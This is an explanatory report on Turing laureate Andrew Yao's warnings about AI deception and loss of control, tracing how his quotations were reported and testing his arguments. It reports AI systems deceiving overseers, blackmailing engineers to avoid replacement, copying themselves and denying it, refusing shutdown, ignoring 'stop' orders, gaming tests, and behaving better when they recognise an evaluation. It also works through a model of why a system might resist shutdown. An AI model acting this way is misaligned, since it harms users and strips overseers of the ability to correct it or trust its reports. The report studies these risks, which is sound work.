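# Andrew Yao's public warnings on AI deception and loss of control, 2023–2025

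## Who Andrew Yao is, what he said about AI risk, and how it was reported

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智), born in Shanghai in 1946, is a Chinese computer scientist who works on the theory of computation, the study of what computers can and cannot do and how much time, memory or communication a task requires. He moved to the United States in 1967, earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and in computer science at the University of Illinois, and taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. Much of his best-known work is in cryptography. In his "millionaires' problem", two rich people want to find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes to each other, and Yao showed how they can. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) describes him as its only Chinese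 winner.

Yao returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. In October 2023 he convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements, with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. He is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which has acted as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes since February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names him as part of the association, alongside Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council.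 Foreign readers may therefore treat Yao's statements on AI risk as close to official, and some have used them that way.

### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

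An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Writers often conflate the two. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) puts loss of control and extinction on one scale of existential risks. But either can occur without the other. At a panel in the US Senate in April 2026, the Montreal researcher David Krueger described a colleague at Meta who asked an AI agent to clean up an inbox (machine transcript in FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*). The agent began to delete all the emails and continued while the owner repeatedly wrote "stop". This was a small loss of control that threatened nobody's survival. Conversely, people could create an existential risk without losing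 control of an AI system, by using an obedient one to design a deadly organism.

The word "control" is ambiguous in the press reports, because it can mean either people's power over a machine or government regulation of an industry. The Chinese verbs Yao used, 管控 and 管制, are ambiguous in the same way, since officials also apply them to traffic and guns.

### What survives of his words

The most extensive direct quotations from Yao on AI risk in these years are in a *China Youth Daily* feature by 李 (2025), or Li in English. Li attended the Fangtang Forum (方塘论坛) at Tsinghua on 23 June 2025, Alan Turing's birthday, and published an eyewitness account nine days later. The forum's theme was the "ethical singularity" of the AI age. It drew about a hundred people, and most of the famous guests came from philosophy and the social sciences. Yao gave the first talk, and the feature quotes him directly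 about half a dozen times. Li admits to being a novice in AI and filled four notebook pages over the whole morning, so the quotations are probably close to what Yao said but not exact.

One English sentence attributed to Yao has reached a much wider audience: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." It appeared in a report by Vanessa Cai in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, on 24 June 2025, under a headline about a Chinese expert's warning of "existential risks". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of catastrophe from superintelligence, repeats it in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Cai's report very likely concerns the Tsinghua talk of the day before, since the date and the two themes, deception and existential risk, fit. No full transcript of that talk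 seems to be public.

Reports of Yao's remarks on other occasions mostly paraphrase him. He often speaks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every July in Shanghai. His keynote there on 4 July 2024 was titled "Research Directions in AI Safety Governance". The fullest English summary is *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), by the session's organiser, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), but it quotes none of his sentences. A day later, the business news site TMTPost published Sun's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (2024), which includes remarks Yao made at the conference. Sun doesn't name the session, so the remarks may come from a different appearance. Jin's interview with Yao at the 2025 conference, for the Shanghai news service Yicai,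 is entirely paraphrased.

The joint statements from the IDAIS meetings are complete and public in both English and Chinese, which makes them the best-preserved texts with Yao's name on them. They are also the least personal, since a signature shows that he would stand behind the wording, not that he would have chosen it. Sources differ on whether he signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025. IDAIS names him among those who attended, but its list of participants marks him as a signatory only for Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The list is probably out of date, because it has no Shanghai mark for Geoffrey Hinton either, and 古 (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, a report for the news site Huanqiu, states that both men signed.

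The table lists these talks, interviews and dialogue statements by date. None of Yao's own remarks in it comes from a transcript. The language given is that of the surviving text, which may differ from the language he spoke.

| Date | Occasion | Language | Gist | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | First IDAIS meeting, Ditchley Park near Oxford | English, Chinese | The world must coordinate on AI safety research and governance | Joint text (IDAIS) |
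| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | English, Chinese | Developers should not cross certain red lines, such as building AI that deceives its creators | Joint text (IDAIS) |
| 4 July 2024 | Keynote at a WAIC forum, Shanghai | English | Large models bring several kinds of risk, existential threats among them, and safety needs basic theory | Organiser's paraphrase (I-AIIG) |
| Published 5 July 2024 | Remarks at WAIC, session not named | English | AI makes data security 100 times harder to manage | Reporter's paraphrase (Sun) |
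| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | English, Chinese | AI safety is a global public good | Joint text (IDAIS) |
| 23 June 2025 | Fangtang Forum, Tsinghua | Chinese | AI is growing more like people, and controlling it will be hard | Quotations and paraphrase (李) |
| Published 24 June 2025 | *South China Morning Post* report, probably on the same talk | English | Sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people | One quoted sentence (MIRI) |
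| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | English, Chinese | Some AI systems already undermine their creators' efforts at control | Joint text (IDAIS; signature per 古) |
| Published 28 July 2025 | Interview at WAIC, Shanghai | English | AGI is coming faster than expected, so safety governance must improve | Reporter's paraphrase (Jin) |

### Headlines and contents

TMTPost's coverage of Yao's 2024 appearances focused on data security. Sun put the hundredfold difficulty of data security in the headline and reported Yao's view that AI amplifies the risks of the internet and growing computing power makes it more frightening, but did not mention existential risk. According to I-AIIG's summary of the keynote, Yao began by listing existential threats alongside informational, physical and biological risks. He then used data security as an example, saying that large models tend to remember private data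 and that research on protecting users is at an early stage.

Still, Sun picked out a real theme in data security. Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave a keynote on it at the same forum as Yao. The Shanghai daily 文汇报 (2024), or *Wenhui Bao*, began its report with the need for international cooperation against extreme risks, then went straight to data security and Guo's call for countries to harmonise their laws. A journalist at the conference could easily have thought that data security was the main news.

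The subheading below TMTPost's headline wrongly attributes to Yao a forecast that AI could raise world output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion. It includes the words "he noted", and "he" can only refer to Yao. Further down, Sun attributes the forecast to Raj Reddy, another Turing Award winner. Sun also reports that Yao quoted Turing as saying nobody can predict what machines will do with enough computing power, but the phrasing sounds more like a summary of Turing than something he wrote.

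The Yicai headline errs in the opposite direction. "Urgent global control" suggests that Yao wants a worldwide authority to rein in AI. In Jin's text, he asks for better safety governance, arguing that AGI is close and lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. He raises loss of control only by noting that several experts have argued that AI may outgrow people and become hard to control. He adds that people everywhere can live better if governance works, and he recommends Shanghai as a world hub for it. The headline's words are closest to Jin's background sentence about the Shanghai statement, which calls on governments and researchers worldwide to keep AI under human control. The headline writer seems to have merged the interview with this joint statement and presented a group's proposal as Yao's own demand. The headline has some basis, since Yao signed the statement, which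 also asks for global red lines and an international body to support them.

The *South China Morning Post* highlighted existential risks in its coverage of Yao's June 2025 talk, while 李 used the headline of a Chinese feature to ask whether a reporter who dozes off at an AI forum will miss the future. Of the two, only the Chinese feature includes Yao's remark about AI destroying the world.

Coverage of Yao's warnings varied in tone, but it didn't divide into softer Chinese reports for readers at home and sharper foreign ones. TMTPost and Yicai are both Chinese outlets writing in English, and one played the danger down while the other played it up. In Chinese, 古 wrote plainly that AI smarter than people might escape human control and bring catastrophe. Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) said the same, and Tsinghua republished it on its site with Yao's name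 in the headline. The texts that state the risk most openly tend to come from the organisers of the dialogues or to follow their statements closely, whereas reporters who have to find one angle in a crowded conference keep only what fits it.

The habit continued in July 2026, when the magazine *China Newsweek* published 王 (2026), *知名院士，发出警醒*, whose title translates roughly as "Famous academician sounds the alarm". The warning is about careers in science, where AI will keep raising the standard for publishable research and universities that adapt slowly will fall behind. The next day, in a talk on the power and limits of AI, Yao told the conference that some mathematical limits bind any AI system, according to 胡 (2026), *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*. He said being clear about where those limits lie is essential for safe and controllable AI, though most of the talk was about science and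 quantum computing. He had also continued to address AI's dangers, joining the fifth IDAIS meeting, on AI-driven attacks, in London that April, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

### How one sentence travelled

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders opened his panel on AI by reading out several warnings. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, then turned to Yao. According to FindTube's transcript, Sanders introduced Yao as "the Turing Award winner", credited him with the view that AI could pose existential risks, and read the sentence about models deceiving people. Sanders gave no date, place or original language for the quotation. A few minutes later he asked the panel whether Hinton and Yao were exaggerating. Max Tegmark of MIT replied that they were "sugar coating it" and that the risk was probably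 well above 20 percent. Yao's remark was now being discussed alongside a probability of extinction, although no report of his talks in the table contains any probability from him.

MIRI used the same sentence three months later and cited the *South China Morning Post*. Sanders can't have taken it from the published memo, which came out after his event. The identical English wording suggests that both quotations come from Cai's report, perhaps through lists of quotations that circulate among AI risk campaigners.

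Sanders used the sentence as evidence that eminent scientists are afraid. MIRI uses it in the memo as evidence that China is willing to coordinate, and so introduces Yao as one of the leaders of CnAISDA, in a list that also includes Xi Jinping and the foreign ministry. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at its centre, that represents China abroad and advises the government. It shows few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models, though some of its members do test them. Singer and colleagues find its leaders credible when they claim government support, but call the exact relationship unclear and suspect that Beijing backs the association mainly because it wants a seat in international discussions. Yao's remark, made at a university forum, is good evidence that a well-connected Chinese scientist is worried, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese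 state would agree to.

MIRI also dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025 and says Yao spoke "not long after". CnAISDA launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. MIRI may have confused the launch date with that of a study it cites, which Singer and colleagues published in June. The error makes the talk look more like an early statement by the new body than it was.

If Cai was reporting the Tsinghua talk, Sanders and MIRI repeated Yao's alarm but left out his time scale, his warning about biology and his proposed remedies. The biggest omission was a concession. In 李's account, Yao said that today's models are not yet brazen enough to have destroyed the world, but that in the long run people must get them under proper control. He also described a second existential danger, unrelated to deceptive AI, in which people might use AI's progress in biology to create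 "mirror life", a hypothetical synthetic organism that could prove deadly. He spent part of the talk on remedies, including AGI with mathematically provable safety. Zeng Yi of Beijing, who was on the Senate panel, could have supplied some of this, since he had spoken at the same forum as Yao in June 2025. But when Sanders put the question to him, he talked about a statement against superintelligence that he supported.

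The English sentence has no exact match in the Chinese account. 李 reports, partly in paraphrase, that existing models have already shown skill at deceiving people (骗人) and insight into human nature, and that the hard question is how to control them once they equal or surpass us. In the English sentence, deception comes later, once models become "sufficiently intelligent". Yao may well have said both things, or he may have made one point that a translator or note-taker changed slightly. The difference matters because an experiment on today's models can test the claim about the present, while the claim about the future needs an argument for why greater intelligence would lead to deception.

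## Yao's claim that intelligent models will deceive people

Yao claimed that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He gave intelligence as the only condition and made no exceptions. The verb in Li's Chinese account of the Tsinghua talk, 骗人, covers both lying to people and swindling them. Chinese has a separate word, 作弊, for cheating in an exam, but English reports of AI misbehaviour often blur the distinction between deception and cheating.

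The sentence is usually quoted without an example, but several were in the news at the time. According to Dawn's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose an engineer's extramarital affair when faced with being unplugged, and OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and then denied it. *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, an interview with Yoshua Bengio from the same month, adds that in a test by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 refused explicit instructions to shut down. In July, Liu Xia of *Science and Technology Daily* reported the same cases to Chinese readers, under a headline about AI learning to "deceive".

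Of these three cases, only o1's denial was clearly an attempt to deceive people. Refusing to shut down is disobedience, and threatening to reveal a real affair is blackmail, which works best if the victim believes something true.

### What counts as deception

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 survey of the field, gives an exact definition of deception. Yao was one of eleven members of its senior advisory panel, which also included Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Guo Yike. He was not a project lead or a core contributor, so he advised on the definition but did not write it.

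The survey borrows its approach from biologists who study animal signals. A harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds, and a biologist can say so without deciding whether the fly means to. In the same way, Chen and colleagues leave aside whether a model has intentions. They consider a signaler that sends a signal *Y* at time *t*, and a receiver who forms a belief *X* and then takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

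- The action *A* brings the signaler an actual or potential gain.
- The action *A* is a reasonable thing to do for someone who believes *X*.
- The belief *X* conflicts with what the signaler itself believes.

The last condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's belief, not with the facts. Suppose a model calculates that a bridge design is unsafe and tells the engineer it is safe, but the calculation was wrong and the design is safe. The engineer now holds a true belief, but under this definition the model has still deceived them. Elsewhere the survey refers simply to false beliefs, and the two versions usually give the same result. A drawback of the formal version is that, although it doesn't require intention, researchers must still find out what a model "believes", usually from its written reasoning or its answers in other settings.

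Deception differs from *hallucination*. If a coding agent asked to repair a program until it passes its tests calls a function that doesn't exist because it wrongly generated the name, it is hallucinating. The user may come to believe something false, but the agent gains nothing by it. Chen and colleagues treat hallucination as a lack of ability, which better data and models should reduce, whereas deception often appears as ability grows.

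If the agent praises the user's clumsy design, it is flattering the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The praise is deceptive only if the agent thinks less of the design than it says and gains something from the praise, such as a good rating. An agent that believes its own praise has just misjudged the design.

If the agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes, it is *reward hacking*, the researchers' term for getting the score without doing the work that the score should measure. The agent can do this openly by saying that it changed the tests, but it deceives if it reports that it repaired the program. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) distinguished reward hacking from strategic deception, listing it as one reason people worry that AI could eventually deceive strategically.

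### From intelligence to deception

The surviving quotations give Yao's conclusion and little of his reasoning. A natural reconstruction has four premises:

1. Training rewards a model for results.
2. Misleading people sometimes brings better results than honesty.
3. A more capable model finds such opportunities more often.
4. People catch a more capable model less often.

Yao's own words partly support the premise about finding opportunities. Li reports that Yao credits today's models with both insight into human nature and skill at deceiving. His worry about controlling systems that equal or surpass people suggests that he also expects detection to get harder. The premises about training and the benefit of misleading people come from other researchers. Yao may well accept them, but he doesn't state them in any report of his talks.

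The premise about training is slightly off, because developers reward results as a grader sees them, and the grader, a person or a program, sees only part of what a model did. If a false report of success looks the same as a true one, both earn the same reward, and the false one may take less work. Chen and colleagues call this reward misspecification and list it, along with imitation of human data, among the sources of an incentive to deceive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a related point in April 2025, writing that the nature of AI training makes it possible for systems to develop an ability to deceive by themselves, in a way that ordinary software never will (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025).

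AI systems can gain an advantage by misleading people. In an earlier survey of AI deception, Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe a game played by CICERO, a system that Meta built for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England against anyone who invaded there. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise, so the betrayal was not a later change of plan. It won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But Diplomacy rewards betrayal much as poker rewards bluffing, so the example is little evidence of how often deception would help a model write software or answer medical questions.

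The premise about capability seems the weakest of the four. A more capable model will find more chances to mislead, but also more honest ways to succeed. A student who has mastered the material has less reason to copy from a neighbour, even if she would be better at it. Deception will become more common only if the first effect is stronger, and the argument does not show that it is.

Chen and colleagues give a more careful version, in which deception requires an incentive, a capability and a trigger, such as weak supervision or pressure from the environment. Their chapter title joins the three with multiplication signs, which, taken literally, means that a brilliant model with no incentive to deceive would not do so. In his sentence, Yao mentions only intelligence. His "will" follows from the survey's account only if incentives and triggers will always be present somewhere. That is plausible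 for systems that serve millions of people under commercial pressure, but it is a claim about developers and markets as much as about intelligence.

A caption near the beginning of the survey makes the much stronger claim that deception is so closely tied to advanced reasoning that nobody can remove it without damaging a model's core intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the later chapters, which recommend better training objectives, fewer tools for models that don't need them, and stress tests. If the caption were right, those measures could only reduce the harm from deception. The survey's three-factor account gives no reason to believe the caption.

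The premise about detection matters during training as well as after release. A grader who misses a deception during training rewards it, which makes the next one more likely. Bengio feared in his interview that a future model might "defeat us with deceptions that we don't anticipate". However, developers can build better detectors and use AI to help check AI, so people's unaided ability to spot a lie is not the right measure of detection.

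Together, the premises make it likely that some capable models will deceive some people unless developers change the incentives. This warning is serious but weaker than the sentence in the newspaper.

### The Shanghai statement

A month after the Tsinghua talk, Yao signed a more cautiously worded group statement at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. The meeting was largely about deception. The statement, as quoted in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), cites growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Yao is listed as a signatory by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive also signed, and on a copy of the IDAIS website.

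The statement is firmer about present systems than in its forecast. It says some of them have both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, meaning that they can do so if someone sets them up to and also that they tend to. Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements placed the risks largely in the future, although the 2024 Beijing statement had already proposed a red line against AI that deceives its creators.

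The signatories ask that developers be required to give assurance that their systems are safe, through evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They also ask countries to agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and researchers to develop systems that are safe by design. According to IDAIS, the scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

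The first two requests rely on somebody being able to tell whether a model is deceiving people. An inspector can count the computer chips in a building, but a model might deceive an inspector who questions it about its honesty. This is probably why Yao's requests include safe design, which is the one closest to his own interests.

### What experiments had shown by mid-2025

In the most relevant early experiment, from 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, had GPT-4 run a simulated stock portfolio. The model was under pressure to perform and received a merger tip that it was not allowed to use. It often traded on the tip and, according to AEI, an American think tank, "consistently hid the genuine reasons" for the trade in reports to its manager. It continued to deceive when the researchers varied the pressure and the risk of getting caught.

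This closely fits the definition in *AI Deception*. The manager formed a belief that conflicted with the model's own record of its reasoning and had no reason to intervene, so the model avoided any penalty. Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, and OpenAI had trained it to be honest, but the researchers had built a situation where being honest meant admitting to a crime.

Apollo's later work provides numbers for the o1 case. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal, let them find documents that conflicted with it, and then questioned them about what they had done. In one scenario, the documents said that developers were about to replace the model. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, a safety report released with the model, o1 tried to copy itself in that scenario 2 percent of the time. The copying was only simulated. But across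 the scenarios where o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of follow-up questions.

Judging by these figures, the dramatic behaviour in the headlines was rare (2 percent), even in a scenario that researchers had designed to bring it out. But once o1 had something to hide, it usually kept hiding it (85 percent). So by the time Yao spoke, he had good grounds to say that models could deceive without being told to. He had less evidence that they "will", and he was inferring a trend from only a handful of models.

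### Low rates and recognised tests

Low rates such as o1's 2 percent depend on what the testers counted, and testers who count only cheating will miss some deception. An agent that never cheats can still mislead people about its work, for instance by not mentioning that a missing file blocked part of it. If the agent detected that the file was missing and the user accepts the work because nobody mentioned it, the omission meets the definition of deception.

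Another reason for caution about low rates is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. By June 2025, according to Fortune, studies had found that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response.

Testers can underestimate how often a model deceives if it recognises some of their tests. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, but deceives at rate *r* in the rest. Testers will then measure a deception rate of (1 − *a*) × *r*. With *a* at 90 percent and *r* at 20 percent, they measure 2 percent. A model that deceives in 2 percent of all situations, whether or not it recognises a test, produces the same result. Testers can't tell the two apart from the rate alone, though the first would be far more dangerous in use.

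The example assumes the worst, since a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and may act as it would have anyway. But there is evidence that the belief can affect behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), published in the same month as Yao's talk, put Claude Opus 4 in a blackmail scenario and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about its situation. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. The researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group, so the belief may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a gap that large means that a low rate of misbehaviour in a recognisable test deserves less trust than the same rate in ordinary use. If a model cheats in half of its tests, however, that is still evidence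 that it misbehaves even when watched.

### Staged tests and real use

Critics can reply that researchers arranged all of these situations. Apollo gave GPT-4 a tip and a demanding manager, and Anthropic's researchers wrote the affair into the emails. A language model is trained on thousands of stories in which a cornered character lies, and it may just be continuing one. Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, granted in his interview that for now "these are controlled experiments."

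The objection has force against the rates, since a percentage from an extreme scenario is a poor guide to how often models deceive in ordinary use. It has less force against the finding that models can deceive, because real work also involves bad managers and missed targets. If models were merely playing a part, they should also stop once they took the victim to be real. Anthropic's blackmail runs are evidence against this, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the scenario was real.

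Incidents in real use would answer the critics more directly. David Krueger told the Senate panel about an agent that kept deleting a real person's emails after orders to stop, in a situation no researcher had scripted. But that agent was disobedient rather than deceptive. CICERO did deceive England with its promise, and nobody had scripted that either, but it was playing a game in which players expect to be betrayed.

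## Why Yao thinks systems smarter than people may escape control

A system that deceives its users can hide faults they would want to correct, so deception is one way people could lose control of it. Yao's concern about control extends beyond deception, and he had raised this broader danger a year before the Tsinghua talk.

### Three kinds of risk

At the opening session of WAIC on 4 July 2024, Yao spoke on a panel with two other Turing Award winners, Raj Reddy and Manuel Blum. According to the Shanghai daily *Xinmin Evening News* (2024), he said that AI brings three kinds of risk: it enlarges the existing risks of the internet, it may upend society by putting people out of work, and it may be disruptive enough to threaten human survival. He added that scientists like him care more about the internet risks and the existential ones.

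Zhang (2024), who covered the same panel for the outlet Hard AI, gives the same division, so it is probably Yao's own rather than a journalist's. Zhang also reports a remark that the Shanghai paper left out. In a rough English translation of Zhang's paraphrase, Yao said that people have created a new species that may be much more powerful than they are, and that how to coexist with it is a major challenge.

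Yao was saying what computer scientists should worry about, and unemployment is not their speciality. He did not call existential risk the most likely or most urgent danger. His concrete example, that AI makes data a hundred times harder to manage, came from the internet risks. Sun put this remark in a headline, so it very likely comes from this panel.

According to I-AIIG's summary of his keynote the same day, Yao again listed existential threats but left out unemployment. He didn't list loss of control as a separate risk on either occasion. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist who spoke at the same forum as the keynote, named unemployment, disorder and loss of control as the three major risks. Yao's category of existential threats is broader than loss of control, since AI could threaten human survival in other ways, such as through the mirror life he warned of in 2025.

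### How far he agrees with the "several experts"

In the July 2025 interview, Yao came closer to discussing control. But according to Jin, he attributed the worry that AI smarter than people would be hard to control to several experts. A short anonymous news item, gmt8press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), reports the same point from the conference and also credits it to AI experts, so the attribution probably came from Yao himself.

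Yao seems to share the worry. In both reports he gives the experts' view as a reason why safety matters more now, which suggests that he agrees with it. At Tsinghua a month earlier, he had said himself that the hard question is how to control models that equal or surpass people. But he is not on record as saying that people *will* lose control, or when. MIRI counts him among those worried about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI", which is fair if it means that he considers the danger real.

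Yao also told Jin that nobody can predict the profound changes AI will bring. I-AIIG and Jin record his hope that people will live better if safety governance works, but that hope depends on keeping AI under control, which is a demanding condition. The anonymous item quotes him calling safety governance "a long-term, systematic and theoretical work", yet he said in the same remarks that AGI is coming faster than people imagined. If he is right about the speed, AGI may be built before the theory needed to govern it is ready.

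### Does the argument hold?

No report shows Yao arguing step by step, but the case he relies on is roughly as follows. People control a system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it goes wrong. AI may come to surpass people, and a more capable system may pursue its goal despite their attempts to correct it. If all of this is true, people may lose control of AI that surpasses them.

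Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave a reason to doubt that today's methods will produce systems smarter than people. In a Shanghai speech in September 2025, reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he argued that AI's reliance on human data is reaching its limits and hinders it from producing new knowledge. He also said that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it.

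Later developments have weakened his technical point. In April 2026, the scientists at the London IDAIS meeting wrote that leading systems find and exploit security holes in every major operating system and browser, some of the most closely examined software in the world. They added that in two years AI had gone from scoring well below PhD-level biologists to outperforming them at designing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Software keeps AI systems where their developers put them, so a system that excels at breaking software might get out even if it is worse than people at other tasks.

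The step about prediction and correction needs amending, because the danger comes only when people can neither predict a system well enough nor correct it in time. On the 2024 panel Yao cited Turing on how unpredictable machines become with enough computing power, but unpredictability alone doesn't remove control. A beginner at chess can't predict a strong program's moves but can still close the program. People can also live with a system they can't correct if they can predict it well enough.

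People may be unable to correct an AI even if it does nothing to resist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and no one can shut down all the copies. The London signatories call such releases "irreversible".

The remaining claim is that a capable system may work against correction. Yao's image of a new species makes this claim look easier to support than it is, because evolution gave animals a drive to survive, while developers don't have to train one into AI models. But a system may resist shutdown without that drive. Suppose its only goal is to finish a task, which it values at *V*. If it accepts shutdown, it gets nothing. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *s*, and if it fails, its developers impose a penalty that it values at *L*. Resisting has the higher expected value whenever *sV* > (1 − *s*)*L*.

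If the penalty is as large as the value of the task, a system does better by resisting when its chance of success is six in ten, but not when it is one in ten. Developers can raise the penalty, but for any fixed penalty there is some chance of success above which the system does better by resisting. Safeguards that deter a weak system may therefore fail with a stronger one that has the same goal.

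Much of the argument depends on the assumption that a system "cares only about finishing a task". It weakens if developers can train a system to value being correctable for its own sake. Whether they can do this reliably is an open question, and o3's refusal to shut down in Palisade's test suggests that they don't always succeed. According to a transcript by the newsletter Pekingnology, Zeng Yi told the Senate panel in April 2026 that there was still no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough". Yao is looking for such a way in mathematics, according to I-AIIG's summary. The argument currently supports the claim that these systems "may escape control", which is roughly what Yao has claimed.

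### Unaccountable developers

Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, a way of verifying by computer that a design meets its specification, sees a different main problem. In an October 2026 interview with Wu (2026), *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, he called it unacceptable that developers decide whether their own systems are safe. He holds that developers must answer for any harm their AI systems do and can't plead that a system was too clever or behaved unpredictably. He opposes slowing AI down. He also suspects that some companies show off their agents' skill at cyberattacks to pressure governments and the public, which he compares to blackmail.

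Sifakis doesn't mention Yao, but his complaint is relevant to Yao's warning, because "smarter than us and hard to control" is very nearly the excuse Sifakis wants to forbid. Stuart Russell had raised a related concern in a public dialogue with Yao in June 2023, when he named the seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies as the most important worry of the moment (Wallstreetcn, *“Turing Award winner” Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell*, 2023).

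Liability would give developers a strong reason to keep their systems under control, but not the ability to do so. It also takes effect after the harm, and works only if the courts still function and the company can pay. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Russell wrote in 2014, in a passage that Brookings quotes, that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all."

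Sifakis's own remarks about self-driving cars support Yao's concern about control, even if Sifakis is right about blame. He told Wu that the industry still lacks adequate scientific methods for judging whether these cars are safe. Millions of simulated miles prove little unless one knows which situations they covered, and a car that performs each manoeuvre reliably may still fail when it must combine them. If inspectors can't determine whether a car is safe, a rule against using unsafe systems will be hard to apply to an AI more capable than they are.

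### A contest over what counts as risk

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy republished, Dong Ting (2025) asks why countries sign declarations and then go back to competing if AI threatens everyone's survival. She argues that defining AI risk has itself become a form of competition. In her account, Americans stress existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes their own companies indispensable. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they have experience as regulators, and China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. She thinks professions compete in the same way, and that computer scientists raise their own value by warning of technical catastrophe.

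Dong discusses Geoffrey Hinton, not Yao, but some of what she says fits Yao well. Yao says that AI safety urgently needs basic theory, which is his own subject, and he recommends Shanghai, where he was born, as a hub for the work. That is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but not to think it false. Dong grants that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

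A simpler solution to her puzzle is that two countries can both believe in a danger and still race towards it, because each fears what the other will do if it stops. In Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Hinton argues that no country wants AI to take over, so any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly share it. He may be too hopeful, since a method for controlling powerful AI would also be useful to an army. But countries would still share an interest in preventing a takeover, whatever terms their governments preferred.

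The vocabulary also differs less by country than Dong suggests. In the Oxford statement of October 2023, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists jointly called AI safety "a global public good" and, in the next paragraph, warned of existential risk.

### What he signed

The Oxford text, published in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is much blunter than anything reporters have attributed to Yao on control. The signatories see "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version of that sentence is stronger, with 将 ("will") where the English has "may".

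The signatories also asked for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits of their developers, and procedures for shutting down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao's comment in the announcement was milder, stressing that people must "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI." Russell said in the same announcement that developers who can't show their systems to be safe can't build or deploy them.

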